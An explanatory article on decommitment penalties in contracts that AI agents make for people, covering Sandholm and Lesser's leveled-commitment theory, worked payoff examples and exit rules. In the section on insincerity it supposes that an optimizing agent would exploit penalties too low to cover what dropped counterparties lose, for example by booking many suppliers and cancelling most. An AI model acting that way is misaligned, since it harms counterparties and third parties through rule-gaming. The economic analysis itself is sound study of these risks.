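# Decommitment penalties for AI agents that make contracts on behalf of people

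## Contracts, paid exit and agents that act for people

A decommitment penalty is a fee that one side of a contract pays the other to leave it, after which it owes nothing more. The two sides agree on the fee when they sign. Hotel cancellation fees work in roughly this way. Computer scientists have studied such penalties since the 1990s as a rule for software agents that negotiate with one another, and the subject has become practical now that agents make real deals for people and firms.

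The principal is the person or firm for whom an agent makes a deal, and it bears the losses if the deal turns out badly. The agent is software, now usually run on a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it). The counterparty is the other side of the contract and may have its own agent.

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate binding supplier contracts in numbers no human team could manage, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Consumers delegate less to agents. ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent pay by card only after the user passes a security check for each purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the company intends to give agents more control over time. In an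 office experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without asking anyone for approval, and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

Principals would like to undo some of these deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the write-up of the office experiment, mentions an employee whose agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the card company Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. A deal that suited everyone when it was made can also become a bad one because a machine broke or a better offer came in. The terms of exit therefore matter, and there are several ways to write them.

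### Three kinds of contract

A full-commitment contract sets out a price and what each side must do, and neither side may leave it. Its weakness is that the two sides fix everything when they know least. A contract that looked profitable at signing may lose money by delivery, and one that nobody would have signed may turn out to have been worthwhile.

A contingent contract deals with this by setting different duties for events named in advance. For example, goods might be due on Friday, but if the port closes, they are due on Monday at five percent off. Such clauses can leave both sides better off on average than any full-commitment contract, and they can make deals possible that would otherwise not happen. But *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives three reasons why contingent contracts suit automated agents badly.

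One problem is that principals do not know everything that might happen. They also have to give the agent what they do know, which Sandholm and Lesser expected to be laborious and prone to error. Language models have probably made this easier, since a principal can now explain in a sentence what once took code. But an agent still cannot write a clause for an event that nobody thought of, and Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* that the language-model agents they tested left out useful contingency clauses unless told to add them. The result is an incomplete contract, one that leaves open what the parties should do in some situations, or demands something that has become impossible.

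The clauses also have to cover combinations of events, because a supplier who might cope with either losing a truck or winning an extra order may not cope with both on the same day. Ten events that each may or may not happen give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. For a busy agent, the relevant events also include the outcome of every other negotiation it is conducting.

The last problem, which better software does not solve, is that only one side can see some events. If a clause excuses the supplier when its machine breaks down, and only the supplier can see the machine, the supplier has a reason to report a breakdown whenever the contract becomes inconvenient. The clause is worth having only if somebody can check the report cheaply and in a way the supplier cannot manipulate.

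Sandholm and Lesser propose a leveled-commitment contract, which replaces the list of events with a penalty for each side that buys release, alongside a price for the work. Each party decides whether to stay based on whatever it can observe, and can leave by paying its penalty, without explaining or proving anything. A larger penalty makes the commitment firmer. With a penalty of zero there is practically no commitment, and a prohibitive penalty in effect makes the contract a full-commitment one.

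Sandholm and Lesser see uses for paid exit beyond coping with bad luck. An agent can bid based on a rough calculation and do the careful one only if it wins, paying to leave if the result is worse than its estimate. It can also take on a bundle of tasks before finding subcontractors for the ones it hopes to pass on. Under full commitment, a cautious agent would have to turn such a bundle down.

### When leaving is worth it

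Suppose a machine shop agrees to make a batch of parts for a buyer for $10,000. The work costs the shop $7,000 and the parts are worth $12,000 to the buyer, so if the shop fulfills the contract, it gains $3,000 and the buyer gains $2,000. The shop can take only one job. Before it starts, a second buyer offers $15,000 for an identical batch. This is the shop's outside offer, the best alternative deal a party has when it decides whether to stay in the contract.

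If the shop takes the stranger's job, it earns $8,000 before any penalty. The buyer loses a gain of $2,000 if it cannot find the parts elsewhere. Together they then gain $8,000 if the shop breaks the contract and $5,000 if it keeps it. Lawyers and economists use the term "efficient breach" for leaving a contract when the parties' total payoff is higher without it. If the shop pays the buyer a penalty of, say, $3,000, the shop ends up with $5,000 and the buyer with $3,000, and both are better off than if the shop had made the parts.

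If the stranger offered only $11,000, leaving would bring the shop $1,000 more than staying but would still cost the buyer $2,000, so together they would be $1,000 worse off. Whether the shop leaves anyway depends on the penalty.

| Outside offer | Penalty | What the shop does | Shop's gain | Buyer's gain | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15,000 | $500 | leaves | $7,500 | $500 | $8,000 |
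| $15,000 | $2,000 | leaves | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| $15,000 | $6,000 | stays | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| $11,000 | $500 | leaves | $3,500 | $500 | $4,000 |
| $11,000 | $2,000 | stays | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| $11,000 | $6,000 | stays | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

The penalty itself moves money from one party to the other and leaves the total alone. What it changes is which offers tempt the shop. With a penalty of *p* the shop leaves whenever the outside offer exceeds $10,000 + *p*, while leaving raises the total only when the offer exceeds $12,000, the value of the parts to the buyer. The two thresholds meet at *p* = $2,000, which is exactly what the buyer stands to lose. A $500 penalty lets the shop walk away for $11,000, which is wasteful, and a $6,000 penalty keeps it from a $15,000 job that would have paid for everyone. (In the top row the exit is efficient but the buyer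 is out of pocket. A buyer who saw that coming would have wanted a lower price, or would not have signed.)

The shop could instead sign a full-commitment contract and ask to be released when the stranger turns up. But by then the buyer knows that the shop has something to gain, and can hold out for nearly all of the $5,000 that leaving is worth to the shop. The stranger also may not wait for the haggling to end. Delay matters less when software agents negotiate, because they can haggle in seconds, but the buyer still has a reason to exaggerate its loss.

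### Penalties, deposits, damages and reputation

A shop pays a decommitment penalty only if it backs out of the contract. This is convenient for an honest shop, but it is also the weak point, because the buyer has to trust that the shop will have the money and hand it over.

With a deposit, the shop instead hands over money or other collateral before performance, gets it back on delivery, and loses it on breach. In blockchain systems, where programs on a shared ledger hold the money, posting a deposit is called "staking" and taking it away is called "slashing". A deposit works even if a party is broke or untraceable by the delivery date, but it ties up the money of every party, including the great majority who would have performed anyway.

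A court awards damages after the breach, usually expectation damages, which put the victim where performance would have put it. In the example that is $2,000 again, provided the court can find out what the parts were worth to the buyer. But the shop has to decide whether to leave before it knows what the court will award. Sandholm and Lesser also point to a difference of purpose. Legal scholarship on penalties has mostly asked what a party should pay once it has broken a contract, and ordinary penalty clauses, such as those for late delivery, are meant to make people keep their contracts. A leveled-commitment contract gives the parties a right to leave at a known price, which they are expected to use sometimes, so "breach" is not quite the right word for leaving one, although the literature uses it.

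A loss of reputation does not compensate the buyer, but it penalizes the shop, because customers who hear what happened go elsewhere. This penalty needs no setup and no court, but it depends on later customers being able to recognize the shop as the one that backed out. A machine shop with a street address is easy enough to recognize, but software that can open a new account is much harder.

### Two ways of being insincere

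So far only the shop has had a reason to leave, and its rule has been to leave when the outside offer minus the penalty is worth more than the contract. When both sides may want to leave, that rule is no longer the best one, because the other party may leave first. The party that waited is then free of the contract, pays nothing, and collects a penalty.

In this example, the offer is $15,000, either side can leave by paying a $2,000 penalty, and the shop must declare before the buyer does. If the shop leaves, it has $6,000. If it keeps quiet and the buyer's plans have changed, the buyer will pay to leave and the shop will have $10,000. If the buyer still wants the parts, the shop must make them and will have $3,000. Keeping quiet therefore has the higher expected payoff for the shop when the chance that the buyer will leave is above three in seven, or about 43%. But if the shop keeps quiet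 and the buyer stays, the two together end up with $5,000 instead of the $8,000 they could have had.

This is called reluctant decommitment. A party stays in a contract it would rather leave, hoping that the other side will leave first and pay the penalty. It is a form of strategic breach, in which a party decides whether to leave based on what the other side is likely to do. Sandholm and Lesser point out that it can keep a contract in force even when both parties would gain by paying to end it. Nobody has lied in the ordinary sense, and the shop may have signed in good faith.

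Insincere commitment happens earlier, when a party signs a contract without intending to perform it. For example, a buyer's agent that needs one batch of parts might sign with ten shops, at a penalty of $50 each. After a week, it keeps the cheapest contract and drops the other nine for $450. Meanwhile, those nine shops have each held a slot open and may have turned work away. The agent has in effect acquired an option, a right to buy with no real duty to do so, for far less than it cost the shops to provide.

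Sandholm and Lesser, however, list a close relative of this behavior among the advantages of leveled commitment. An agent can offer the same job to several parties at once and back out of all but one, which is quicker than asking them in turn. Whether this is a sensible search or an abuse seems to depend on whether the penalty covers what the dropped parties lose. A capable optimizer, meaning an agent that finds and uses any profitable strategy the rules allow, including ones their designer did not foresee, would presumably look for cases where the penalty does not cover those losses.

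A penalty that fully covers the counterparty's loss can still leave harm to third parties uncompensated. A firm might book a shop's only slot to keep a rival from getting it, then cancel when it is too late for the rival to find another. The penalty compensates the shop but not the rival, who was never a party to the contract.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest contracts between computers allowed free exit. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how machines in a network can share out work. A machine with a task to hand out, the manager, broadcasts an announcement with a deadline. Idle machines that meet the requirements send bids, the manager ranks them, and the best bidder gets the contract. The winner may split the task and become the manager for the parts. In Smith's example, sensors and processors spread over a wide area together map vehicle traffic. Through announcements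 and bids, processors choose sensors by type and location, and each sensor chooses the nearest manager.

Sandholm and Lesser recount that in that protocol, a manager could cancel a contract by sending a termination message, without paying a penalty, even after the contractor had done part of the work. This was harmless because the machines had no separate interests. Wasted work was a loss to the whole network, and the manager could weigh that loss against the benefit of stopping.

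The same rule makes little sense when the machines belong to different firms, because a contractor that may lose its half-finished work without compensation has good reason to bid high or not bid at all. Researchers who designed negotiation systems for self-interested agents generally made every contract binding instead, which brought back the problems of full commitment.

In work from 1995 and 1996, Sandholm and Lesser proposed an option between those extremes, in which a party can leave a contract by paying a penalty. In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996), they argued that paid exit makes deals more efficient and can make a contract individually rational in cases where no full-commitment contract is. A contract is individually rational if each side expects at least as much from it as from having no contract. They also claimed that the advantage survives when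 both parties decide strategically whether to leave. This second claim is surprising, given how reluctant decommitment affects the machine shop and its buyer, and explaining why it holds requires a formal model of the two-party game.

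## Theory: two parties who may each pay to leave a contract

Sandholm and Lesser model a buyer that needs one job done and a supplier that can take on one job. While they negotiate, neither knows what terms it will find elsewhere. The buyer's outside offer, *x*, is the lowest price at which another supplier will do the job. The supplier's outside offer, *y*, is the highest price that another buyer will pay. Both parties know how likely the different values of *x* and *y* are. The two offers are independent, so a party that sees its own offer learns nothing about the other's.

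Whatever happens, the buyer gets its job done and the supplier does one job. The value of the job and the cost of doing it therefore don't affect the comparison, which depends only on prices and penalties.

The game has two stages. In the contracting stage the parties either agree on a price *p* and two penalties, dB for the buyer and dS for the supplier, or sign nothing and wait for their outside offers. Each then learns its own outside offer but not the other's. In the decommitting stage each decides whether to leave. A party that leaves pays its penalty to the other, and both take their outside offers. If neither leaves, the supplier does the job for *p*. Penalties cannot be negative, so neither party is ever paid for leaving.

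Both parties care only about their average result, so the buyer signs if it expects to pay no more in total than the average of *x*, and the supplier signs if it expects to receive at least the average of *y*. Often either no contract is acceptable to both or many are, and Sandholm and Lesser do not try to predict which of these the parties would choose.

### How good an offer has to be

A buyer that ignores the supplier's plans leaves if *x* is below *p* − dB, and a supplier that ignores the buyer's plans leaves if *y* is above *p* + dS. These are the naive thresholds. Reluctant decommitment means leaving only for an offer better than the naive threshold. How much better the offer must be depends on who has to declare first and on what happens if both want to leave.

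Suppose the supplier has to declare first. If it leaves, the buyer is already free and has no reason to pay to leave. If it stays, it can no longer free the buyer by leaving, so the buyer uses its naive threshold. The supplier can therefore calculate qB, the probability that the buyer will leave if the supplier stays, as the probability that *x* is below *p* − dB.

By leaving, the supplier gets *y* − dS. If it stays, it gets *y* + dB with probability qB, because the buyer leaves and pays, and otherwise it does the job for *p*. So it leaves when

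*y* − dS > qB(*y* + dB) + (1 − qB)*p*,

which rearranges to

*y* > *p* + (dS + qB·dB)/(1 − qB).

A naive supplier would leave for an offer that beats the contract price by dS. The formula sets a higher threshold for two reasons. First, a supplier that leaves gives up its chance of collecting the buyer's penalty, which accounts for the term qB·dB. Second, it pays dS even if the buyer was about to free it at no charge, but leaving improves its price only if the buyer would have stayed. The gain in those cases has to cover the penalty in all cases, which accounts for the division by 1 − qB.

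An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, simplify the problem by giving both sides the same penalty. The offer then has to beat the contract price by the penalty times (1 + qB)/(1 − qB), which is three times the penalty if the buyer is as likely to leave as to stay. For the machine shop in the earlier example, the formula gives the same cutoff of three in seven.

If both parties declare at the same moment, both may leave, and the contract has to provide for that. One rule is that each then pays the other. With qS as the probability that the supplier leaves, the buyer leaves when

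*x* < *p* − dB/(1 − qS),

and the supplier leaves when

*y* > *p* + dS/(1 − qB).

Under this rule, a party that leaves still collects the other's penalty if the other leaves too, so leaving does not forfeit that income. The party hesitates only because the other might leave anyway, which would release it from the contract without a penalty.

The other rule is that neither pays if both leave. The conditions become

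*x* < *p* − dB − qS·dS/(1 − qS)

for the buyer and

*y* > *p* + dS + qB·dB/(1 − qB)

for the supplier. Here a party never pays for a release it would have had anyway, so its own penalty enters undivided. But if the other side was going to leave, a party that sat still would have collected a penalty, and by leaving it forfeits that money.

Under either simultaneous rule, each side's threshold depends on the other's. If the buyer becomes more reluctant to leave, qB falls, and the supplier has less reason to wait. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of thresholds that are best replies to each other. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives procedures for computing it and extends them to contracts with more than two parties.

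One party's reluctance disappears when a penalty is prohibitive or close to zero. If one penalty is prohibitive, the party that owes it never leaves, so the other gains nothing by waiting and returns to its naive threshold. As the supplier's penalty approaches zero, the effect depends on who pays when both parties leave. If both pay, the supplier becomes naive because leaving costs it almost nothing. If neither pays, the buyer becomes naive because it has almost no penalty to collect.

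### A pair that should not trade on average

In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, *x* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and *y* anywhere from 0 to 110. The buyer therefore expects to pay 50 elsewhere, and the supplier expects to get 55. No full-commitment contract is individually rational, because the supplier would want at least 55 and the buyer would refuse to pay more than 50.

On average, then, these two would do better not to deal with each other. But the buyer may find nothing below 90 and the supplier nothing above 30, in which case dealing with each other saves the pair 60. If either can pay to leave the contract, they can keep the deal in such cases and drop it in many of the others.

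Suppose the contract price is 52.5, the penalties are 30 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier, and the supplier declares first. The buyer leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, which has a 22.5% chance of happening. The supplier leaves only for an offer above 52.5 + (20 + 6.75)/0.775, or about 87, whereas a naive supplier would leave for anything above 72.5. Strategic waiting cuts the chance that the supplier leaves from 34% to 21%.

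Both parties still gain substantially from signing. The table gives the buyer's average total cost and the supplier's average total income, including penalties. The difference between the two is their joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Buyer's cost | Supplier's income | Joint payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 50.0 | 55.0 | 5.0 |
| Full commitment at 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Paid exit, supplier declares first | 45.8 | 61.7 | 15.9 |

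The joint payoff under full commitment is zero because the price only moves from one party to the other. (In the notation of the paper, where a cost is a negative payoff, the buyer gets −45.8 under paid exit and −50 without a contract.)

If the contract ends, the pair receives *y* from one outsider and pays *x* to another. If it stands, they receive nothing. Their joint payoff is therefore highest if the contract ends exactly when *y* is higher than *x*, which gives an average of about 20.15. A contingent contract could achieve this if each side could verify the other's offer. Paid exit gives an average of 15.9, about 4.3 less. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from contracts that stand when they should end, which happens in about 19% of cases. About 3% of cases have the opposite error, where a contract ends that was worth keeping.

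Strategic waiting causes less than half of the loss. If the supplier used its naive threshold of 72.5, the joint payoff would be about 17.8. The remaining gap of about 2.4 arises because each party decides based on its own offer and a fixed penalty, and cannot know the other's offer.

Sandholm and Lesser work through the two simultaneous rules with different penalties, 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the supplier. It is useful to compare that contract's results under all three rules with the results if both parties were naive.

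| Exit rule | Buyer leaves below | Supplier leaves above | Joint payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both naive | 26.25 | 82.5 | 17.1 |
| Both declare at once, neither pays if both leave | 19.0 | 88.7 | 14.9 |
| Both declare at once, both pay if both leave | 20.5 | 90.2 | 14.9 |
| Supplier declares first | 26.25 | 102.5 | 13.2 |

Having to go first makes the supplier ignore nearly every offer it could get. The bottom row does not show that this rule is the worst, because the penalties suit it badly. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) proves that all the rules do equally well once the price and penalties fit the rule.

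The table also contradicts a result in the paper. Sandholm and Lesser claim that, for a given chance that the other side leaves, a party is most reluctant to leave when it declares first, less so when both pay, and least when neither pays. The claim about going first is correct. But the buyer in the table holds out for a lower price when neither pays (19.0) than when both do (20.5), so it is more reluctant when neither pays. Subtracting the formulas shows that the supplier's threshold when both pay exceeds its threshold when neither pays by qB(dS − dB)/(1 − qB), which is negative if the buyer has the larger penalty. The ranking of the simultaneous rules therefore holds only for a party whose own penalty is at least as large as the other side's. This does not affect the main theorems, but a designer who picked the "neither pays" rule to make everyone less hesitant could make one side more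 hesitant.

### Why the advantage survives strategic waiting

If there is a limit to how good outside offers can be, the best leveled-commitment contract is never worse than the best full-commitment one, because penalties can be set high enough that neither party would ever leave.

It is less obvious that the parties can do better with paid exit. It lets them act on what they learn after signing, but while more information never hurts a person deciding alone, on average, it can hurt two people in a game. Sandholm and Lesser illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and they get 2 points between them. If they choose by pressing unlabeled buttons, they have to press at random, and their combined score averages 4.5 points. Similarly, the losses from each party waiting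 for the other to leave first might have cancelled the benefit of the new information.

Their first theorem, the enabling theorem, is that in some situations no full-commitment contract is individually rational but a leveled-commitment contract is. One example is enough to prove this, and the pair with average offers of 50 and 55 is one under all three exit rules.

The second theorem is more general. It covers any full-commitment contract, at a price P, that both sides would sign. Some leveled-commitment contract gives both parties a higher expected payoff than this one if there is an upper limit to what the supplier could be offered elsewhere and some chance that *x* falls below the average of *y*. The same holds if *x* has a lower limit and there is some chance that *y* exceeds the average of *x*. These conditions are weak, since they amount to some chance that one party will find an offer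 good enough to make up for the other's average loss.

The proof constructs the contract by setting the supplier's penalty so high that no possible offer would tempt it to leave, which is why *y* needs an upper limit. It then raises the price by a small amount, from P to P + *e*, and sets the buyer's penalty equal to the new price minus the average of *y*. The supplier gets P + *e* if the buyer stays. If the buyer leaves, the supplier gets the average of *y* from someone else plus the penalty, which also adds up to P + *e*, so it is better off by *e* in both cases.

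The buyer knows that the supplier will not leave, so it uses its naive threshold, which equals the average of *y* under this penalty. Let D be the average amount by which *x* falls below that threshold when the buyer leaves. The option to leave saves the buyer qB·D on average, while the higher price costs it *e*. Any *e* between zero and qB·D makes both parties better off.

In one example, *x* lies anywhere from 0 to 100, *y* lies anywhere from 0 to 80, and the parties would have signed a full-commitment contract at 45. The average of *y* is 40. The buyer's outside price, *x*, will be below 40 in 40% of cases, by an average of 20, so the option to leave is worth 8 to the buyer. If the contract price rises by half of that, to 49, and the buyer's penalty is set at 9, the buyer's expected cost falls from 45 to 41 and the supplier's expected income rises from 45 to 49.

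The advantage survives because the parties can always choose a contract in which neither party waits strategically. The proof avoids reluctant decommitment by giving only one side a usable exit, so it does not show that two-sided exit is harmless. The worked example suggests that two-sided exit does some harm.

Not every leveled-commitment contract beats full commitment. If both penalties are zero, there is in effect no contract, which is worse than full commitment whenever the buyer expects to pay more elsewhere than the supplier expects to get there. In the main example, with the price at 52.5 and a supplier that will never leave, both parties gain from signing only if the buyer's penalty is between 2.5 and about 30. Below that range the supplier is better off without the contract, and above it the buyer is. If instead the buyer will never leave, both gain only if the supplier's penalty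 is between 2.5 and about 34.

### When only one side's situation can change

In many contracts, one party is surer of its alternatives than the other. A small supplier may know exactly what its other customer will pay, while the buyer's agents search the market every hour. Sandholm and Lesser therefore also consider a supplier whose outside offer is certain and stays open. Such a supplier never leaves a contract that it was strictly better off signing, because it learns nothing afterwards that would give it a reason to leave. The buyer knows this and uses its naive threshold. All the exit rules then give the same result, reluctant decommitment disappears, and both theorems still hold.

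A contract of this sort looks like a financial option held by the buyer. But the holder of an option pays for it even without exercising it, whereas a buyer under a leveled-commitment contract pays the penalty only if it leaves. The supplier has to recover the cost of being on call through the price or the penalty.

The supplier is worse off if its outside offer expires before the buyer decides whether to leave. The supplier turns down other work to sign, and if the buyer then leaves, it has only the penalty and some poorer fallback. In this case, an exit makes the pair worse off whenever the buyer's new price is higher than the supplier's fallback. Sandholm and Lesser prove that if the fallback is no higher than the average price the buyer finds in the cases where it leaves, the contract cannot improve on full commitment or make a deal possible where full commitment fails.

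They consider this a narrow exception, since it rules out paid exit altogether only if the fallback is very poor. If the fallback is above the lowest price the buyer might find, a high enough penalty will still limit exits to those that help. But a penalty that worked well while the supplier's other offer was open may be much too low a day later. For a supplier that reserves capacity, the timing of an exit can matter as much as the penalty.

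### Wrong beliefs about the other side

The thresholds above assume that both parties know how likely each outside offer is. An agent that has just met its counterparty may badly misjudge these probabilities, and Sandholm and Lesser ask who then bears the loss.

If both sides face uncertain offers, one party's mistake can hurt the other. In the contract with penalties of 30 and 20, suppose the supplier wrongly thinks the buyer's outside price will be between 0 and 50 rather than between 0 and 100. It then puts the chance that the buyer will leave at 45% instead of 22.5%. The supplier's threshold for leaving rises to about 113, which is more than anyone will offer it, so it never leaves. The buyer, whose beliefs were correct, can therefore no longer collect the penalty of 20. Its expected cost rises from 45.8 to 49.97, which removes nearly all of its gain from signing. The supplier loses only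 about 1.9.

A buyer in this position has to consider both what the supplier believes and what offers the supplier is likely to receive. Sandholm and Lesser call this counterspeculation. It makes contracts harder to evaluate, because two agents that agree on every fact about the market may still value the same contract differently if they have different views of each other.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that if only one side's outside offer is uncertain, a party with correct beliefs gets, on average, exactly what it expected, whatever the other side believes. But a mistaken party can lose heavily. In their example, a supplier turns down a firm offer of 55 to sign at 60 with a buyer who can leave by paying a penalty of 10. If the buyer leaves, the supplier gets only the penalty. The supplier believes that the buyer will find nothing below 50 elsewhere, so it expects the buyer to stay and pay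 60. In fact, the buyer's outside price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the buyer leaves half the time. On average, the supplier gets 35, which is 20 less than the offer it turned down, and the buyer pays 2.5 less than it would have without the contract.

This contract is unattractive for the two parties together, but both sign it willingly. A buyer that knew better would have no reason to say so. The individual-rationality test only guarantees that each party expects to gain, so it protects a principal only as well as the principal's agent can estimate how often the other party will leave.

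### Advice to market designers

Sandholm and Lesser's main recommendation is that the parties choose the penalties for each contract when they sign it, instead of having the market fix them for everyone, because the right penalties depend on the parties' prospects and beliefs. They do not expect anyone to calculate the penalties by hand. Sandholm (1999), in *eMediator*, describes a web service that did the calculation. The user drew or typed in the likelihood of each outside offer, and the program returned a price and penalties for each exit rule.

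Decommitment penalties are appealing in large part because the parties know in advance what leaving will cost. In the US Federal Communications Commission's radio spectrum auctions, by contrast, bidders could withdraw their bids but had to make up the difference if the licence then sold for less. This protected the seller, but bidders had to decide whether to withdraw before they knew what it would cost them, and the seller had no matching right to take a licence back.

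The exit rules give the same total payoff once the parties have adjusted the contract to each rule, so Sandholm and Lesser compare them on other grounds. If both parties find offers good enough to leave for, the "both pay" rule produces two payments, declaring in turn produces one, and the "neither pays" rule produces none. But declaring in turn is easier to play. The second party's decision is trivial, the first can find its best choice by reasoning backwards from it, and there is only one equilibrium. Simultaneous exit can have several equilibria, so each party has to guess which one the other has in mind. Agents from different makers may reason quite differently, so for them ease of play seems a better reason to choose a rule than saving a payment.

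Any rule about who declares when needs enforcing, because each party would like to speak last. An agent that hears its counterparty leave can always say that it meant to stay, and collect the penalty. Where there is no trusted intermediary, Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each agent send its decision in encrypted form and release the key only after it has received the other's encrypted decision. Neither can then change its answer after reading the other's. (An agent could still read the other's answer and then refuse to hand over its own key, so the contract would also need a penalty for silence.)

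In a market with many such contracts, one exit may make another worthwhile, which may trigger a third. Two agents may also leave a contract, sign an identical one later, and repeat the cycle. Sandholm and Lesser propose that an offer should lapse once someone has accepted it and either party has left the contract, and that penalties should rise over time. Low penalties at the start let agents try out combinations of deals, and higher ones later stop them from leaving old contracts. The increase has to depend at least partly on calendar time. If it depends only on the time since each contract was signed, agents that do not look ahead can reset the penalty by signing again, and the cycle may never end.

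In an early application of this theory, Mitsubishi used leveled-commitment contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan, according to Sandholm and Lesser.

### What the assumptions exclude

The benefit of paid exit depends heavily on the two outside offers being independent. If a commodity has a single market price, *x* and *y* are always equal. Ending the contract then gives the pair *y* − *x*, which is zero, the same as keeping it. Paid exit would only decide which of them gains from a price change. The model fits best where the parties' circumstances change separately, as when one firm's machine breaks down or another's customer cancels. Agents trading something with a posted price have much less to gain from paid exit.

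In the theory, both parties are also neutral toward risk. A small supplier might accept a lower average income if it were certain, and full commitment provides that certainty. Sandholm and Lesser point out that a suitable price and penalties can shift risk onto whichever party minds it less. But when attitudes to risk differ, the exit rules no longer do equally well, and the best one depends on how much risk each party will bear. Maximizing average profit is the wrong goal for an agent whose principal could not survive one bad month.

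The joint payoff leaves out any harm to third parties. The model also limits each party to one contract at a time, so it doesn't cover a buyer that signs with ten suppliers and drops nine of them. It assumes that a party that leaves will pay the penalty.

The theory also assumes that the parties meet only once. An agent that expects to deal with the same counterparty again may stay in a contract it would otherwise leave, or may let the other party out for a low penalty in the hope of similar treatment later. Sajja and Zimmermann suggest that repeated dealings may be needed to deter breaches too small to make the victim regret having signed.

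Finally, the theory assumes that nothing either party does after signing changes what the contract is worth. In practice, suppliers order materials and buyers plan around a delivery date, and both spend more when they are confident the other side will stay. A penalty that leads the parties to leave exactly when they should may still lead them to spend too much or too little beforehand.

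## Theory: how large the penalty should be

The standard answer is that a penalty should equal the loss that leaving causes the other side. For the machine shop, that was $2,000, the gain its buyer would miss. A buyer who receives this sum is as well off as if the shop had made the parts, so any overall gain or loss from leaving goes to the shop. The shop then does best for itself by leaving only when that makes the two better off in total.

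Courts apply the same principle after a breach when they award expectation damages. Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, express the reasoning algebraically. Let *v* be the value of the goods to the buyer, *p* the price, and *c* the seller's cost of delivering, including any better offer it turns down. A seller that must pay *v* − *p* for not delivering will deliver whenever its loss from delivering, *c* − *p*, is smaller. Since *p* cancels, the seller delivers exactly when *c* is below *v*.

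A decommitment penalty has to be set before anyone knows how large the loss will be, so the natural choice is the loss that the parties expect.

### Setting the penalty at the expected loss

In the main example, the buyer's outside price *x* is between 0 and 100 and the supplier's outside offer *y* is between 0 and 110. Suppose the contract price is 45 and only the supplier may leave. If it does, the buyer pays 50 elsewhere on average, 5 more than the contract price, so the penalty should be 5.

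The supplier then leaves when *y* is above 50. Leaving also helps the pair in these cases, since they receive *y* from one outsider and pay an average of 50 to another. The supplier leaves in 55% of cases, when the offer averages 80, and the joint payoff over all cases averages about 16.4. The table compares this penalty with a lower and a higher one.

| Supplier's penalty | Supplier leaves above | Buyer's cost | Supplier's income | Joint payoff |
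| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45 | 48.0 | 64.2 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 50 | 45.0 | 61.4 | 16.4 |
| 40 | 85 | 37.0 | 47.8 | 10.8 |

With no penalty, the supplier leaves for offers between 45 and 50, which are too low to cover the buyer's extra cost. With a penalty of 40, it turns down offers between 50 and 85. It would not sign a contract with that penalty, because it expects to get 55 with no contract. At a price of 45, it would accept a penalty of up to about 18.

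Small errors in the penalty cause little loss. Setting it 5 too low loses about 0.1, while setting it 35 too high loses about 5.6. The loss grows with the square of the error because a small error affects only the exits that make little difference either way. A designer can therefore work with a rough estimate of the other side's loss, but not with one that is several times too large.

A court can look at what the buyer actually paid elsewhere, but it does not make the buyer hand over its savings if it finds something cheaper. *Automating the Dispute Resolution in a Task Dependency Network* (Letia and Groza, 2013) gives formulas for software agents that follow this practice, setting damages to zero when the calculated loss is negative. In the example, the supplier would owe *x* − 45 if *x* is above 45 and nothing otherwise, which averages 15.1 rather than 5. If the supplier has to decide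 before it knows *x*, it leaves only for offers above about 60, and the joint payoff falls to 15.9, slightly less than with the fixed penalty.

### When both sides can leave

If both parties can leave, how much one loses when the other leaves depends on whether it would have stayed. In the example, the joint payoff is highest if the buyer leaves when *x* is below 33.3 and the supplier leaves when *y* is above 66.7. A buyer that wants to stay then has an outside price between 33.3 and 100, or 66.7 on average, so the supplier leaves exactly when its outside offer is higher than what the abandoned buyer can expect to pay. Likewise, the buyer leaves exactly when its outside price is lower than what the abandoned supplier can expect to receive. The joint payoff is about 18.5, out of a possible 20.15.

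Each exit rule needs different penalties to produce those two thresholds, because the parties hesitate to exit more under some rules than under others. At a price of 50, the best penalties are as follows.

| Exit rule | Buyer's penalty | Supplier's penalty | Joint payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier declares first | 16.7 | 5.6 | 18.5 |
| Buyer declares first | 3.5 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Both at once, both pay if both leave | 10.1 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
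| Both at once, neither pays if both leave | 8.6 | 12.3 | 18.5 |

This is an example of the equivalence that Sandholm and Zhou proved. The joint payoff depends only on the two thresholds, and every rule has two penalties that can be used to set them.

It also means that strategic waiting need not leave the pair worse off. The contract in the earlier example, with a price of 52.5 and penalties of 30 and 20, did worse because those penalties were too high for parties that were already hesitating. With the supplier declaring first, the best penalties at that price are about 19 and 3. A designer who expects agents to wait for each other should set lower penalties to compensate.

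The parties can still use the price to divide the gain. When the supplier declares first, they can raise the price by 1, raise the buyer's penalty by 1 and lower the supplier's penalty by 1. Neither party's threshold for decommitting changes, and the buyer pays the supplier 1 more on average. Sandholm and Zhou show that the parties can split the gain in any way that benefits both without reducing the total.

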